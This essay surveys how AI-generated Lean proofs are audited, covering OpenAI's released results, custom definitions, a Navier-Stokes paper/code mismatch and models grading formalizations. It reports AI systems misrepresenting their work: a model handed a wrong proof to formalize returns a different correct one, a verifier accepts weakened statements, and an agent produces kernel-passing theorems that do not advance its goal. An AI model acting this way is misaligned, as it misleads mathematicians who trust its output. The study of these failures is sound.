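On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this material a person would have to read. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, about 0.26% of the total. The longest statement is under 11 KB.

Those short files are hard to read because they contain 218 purpose-built definitions supporting 38 theorem statements. They import Mathlib but define their own versions of the main concepts. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about lattices that matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. Somebody has to compare each definition with the standard meaning. OpenAI labels the review "agent-reviewed" in its records, which suggests that a model did this. Kallel and El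 Louadi acknowledge that the label doesn't rule out that a person read the statements.

OpenAI's model proposed counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which states, roughly, that a certain kind of group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. A critique appeared within a day, arguing that the groups failed one of the conjecture's conditions. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, which looked machine-written, and other readers found an apparent error in it. Four weeks later the public dispute was still unresolved, and some participants had asked language models which side was right.

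Kallel and El Louadi treat this as the community's failure to settle what the formal proof means. But by their own account, the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If that is right and the kernel works, the groups constructed in Lean satisfy the condition. A critic would have to show that the groups in the paper differ from those in Lean, or find fault with another definition.

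Kallel and El Louadi identify a definition that needs a specialist's attention. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. The file defines one property of a group using only spaces at the same level as the group, but the usual definition has no such limit. Kallel and El Louadi don't call this an error. The restriction may be harmless, but Lean's kernel can't check whether it is.

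Later work supports the main conclusion. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results. The assessments came from a review project in which they took part. No confirmed error in a main result remained. They also report that the mathematician Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture. Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false, but it gives only one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem asserts an infinite family.

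The assessments varied in depth, and some chapters had only one assessment. One objection was a reading error, caused when the program that extracted the PDF's text dropped a bar over a symbol and so changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

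A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, because the Lean proof may use a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1.

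When the model was asked to translate an incorrect written proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof of the theorem that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof was still wrong, so anyone who took Lean's approval as a check on it would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the Lean code in a much more important case, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result is that a solution can "blow up", or stop being well behaved after a finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. A second estimate, on pressure, differs in both its conclusion and its proof.

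They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and the main theorem may need only a weaker lemma. But a mathematician who uses the stronger lemma from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

A paper can also be hard to check even when Lean has verified its theorem. For one of the ten August results, on the volume of convex bodies, the Lean version had no gaps, but a reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps in the written proof were too compressed to verify.

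### Can a model check the statement?

Developers increasingly have models compare formal statements with their sources. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol translated textbook mathematics while separate agents reviewed the statements. The paper distinguishes the agents' verdicts, which it treats as judgements, from Lean's check of the proofs.

A model judging whether a statement has been properly formalized can be too lenient or too strict. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as properly formalized were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never accepted a weakened statement, but it accepted only 52.4% of the properly formalized ones. The two models resemble the lenient and strict verifiers of written proofs, but here the kernel has already checked the reasoning.

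Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten projects on faster integer multiplication, hosted on Prove2Me, the platform that Claude's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Of the five projects that the platform marked as "Proved", three established their claims in full and two established only special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 21 theorems that passed the kernel, but none of them helped complete the open theorem it was supposed to prove.

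Definitions seem to be a particular weakness. An expert who reviewed a model's Lean code for *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) found that the definitions were the worst part, with dozens that were too specific and often unnecessary. The criticism was mostly about whether others could reuse the code, but unnecessary definitions also give an auditor more to read and more places to check for mistakes.

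Human experts can trace the definitions in a formal statement themselves. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a quantum complexity theorem for which models wrote all the Lean code. An author of the original paper and the project team then traced every definition in the main statement down to Lean's basic concepts, looking for extra assumptions or a weakened conclusion. This check requires someone who understands the theorem and can read Lean.

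### Is the remaining audit a small job?

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that once people have verified the statement, correctness depends only on the proof checker's kernel, and they can spend the time they save on judging whether the result matters. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that such tools would find errors in the literature and reduce referees' work.

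Computer-checked proof most plausibly removes the need to trust the model when a theorem uses familiar concepts. *FormaTheoria* (2026), another project on finite groups, states the Feit–Thompson theorem entirely in Mathlib's terms, so an auditor has no new definitions to check, however long the proof is. The theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from commutative groups.

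Kallel and El Louadi expect expert reading to become the bottleneck. If models produce 50 formal results a month in one specialty and each takes eight hours to audit, experts with a combined 40 hours a month can audit only five, and the backlog grows by 45 every month. Making proofs easier to produce would only make it grow faster. Referees who read a proof line by line could also notice when its statement made no sense, and they lose that chance when Lean checks the proof instead.

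Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle whether a statement matches its intended meaning. A formal comparison would need a formal version of the intended question, and someone would have to check that version too. This means a proof assistant can't certify the match, but a model might still judge it as well as a person, whose judgement isn't a formal proof either. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem. That rules out a perfect method for every possible text, but it doesn't predict how often a model will misstate an ordinary theorem.

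Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, may be an early example of a backlog in reviewing computer-checked proofs. Media reports in December 2026 credited it with 2,616 solutions. In Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo writes that thousands of its machine-accepted submissions need further judgement and that many address the wrong question. DeMillo has long criticized claims made for formal verification, and his short post doesn't give the share of the 2,616 solutions that are sound.

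In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to how people received the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. He says they treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the papers. He believes results that Lean has verified, but compares this to trusting an authority, because he hasn't followed the arguments himself. His objection is partly about understanding, which Lean's verification doesn't provide even when the formal statement is correct and the kernel is sound.

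The size of the backlog will depend on how long each audit takes. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist and naming the expert who reviewed each statement. Their evidence comes from two OpenAI releases, and they assume the number of qualified readers will stay about the same for several years. More mathematicians are learning Lean, which should eventually ease the shortage.
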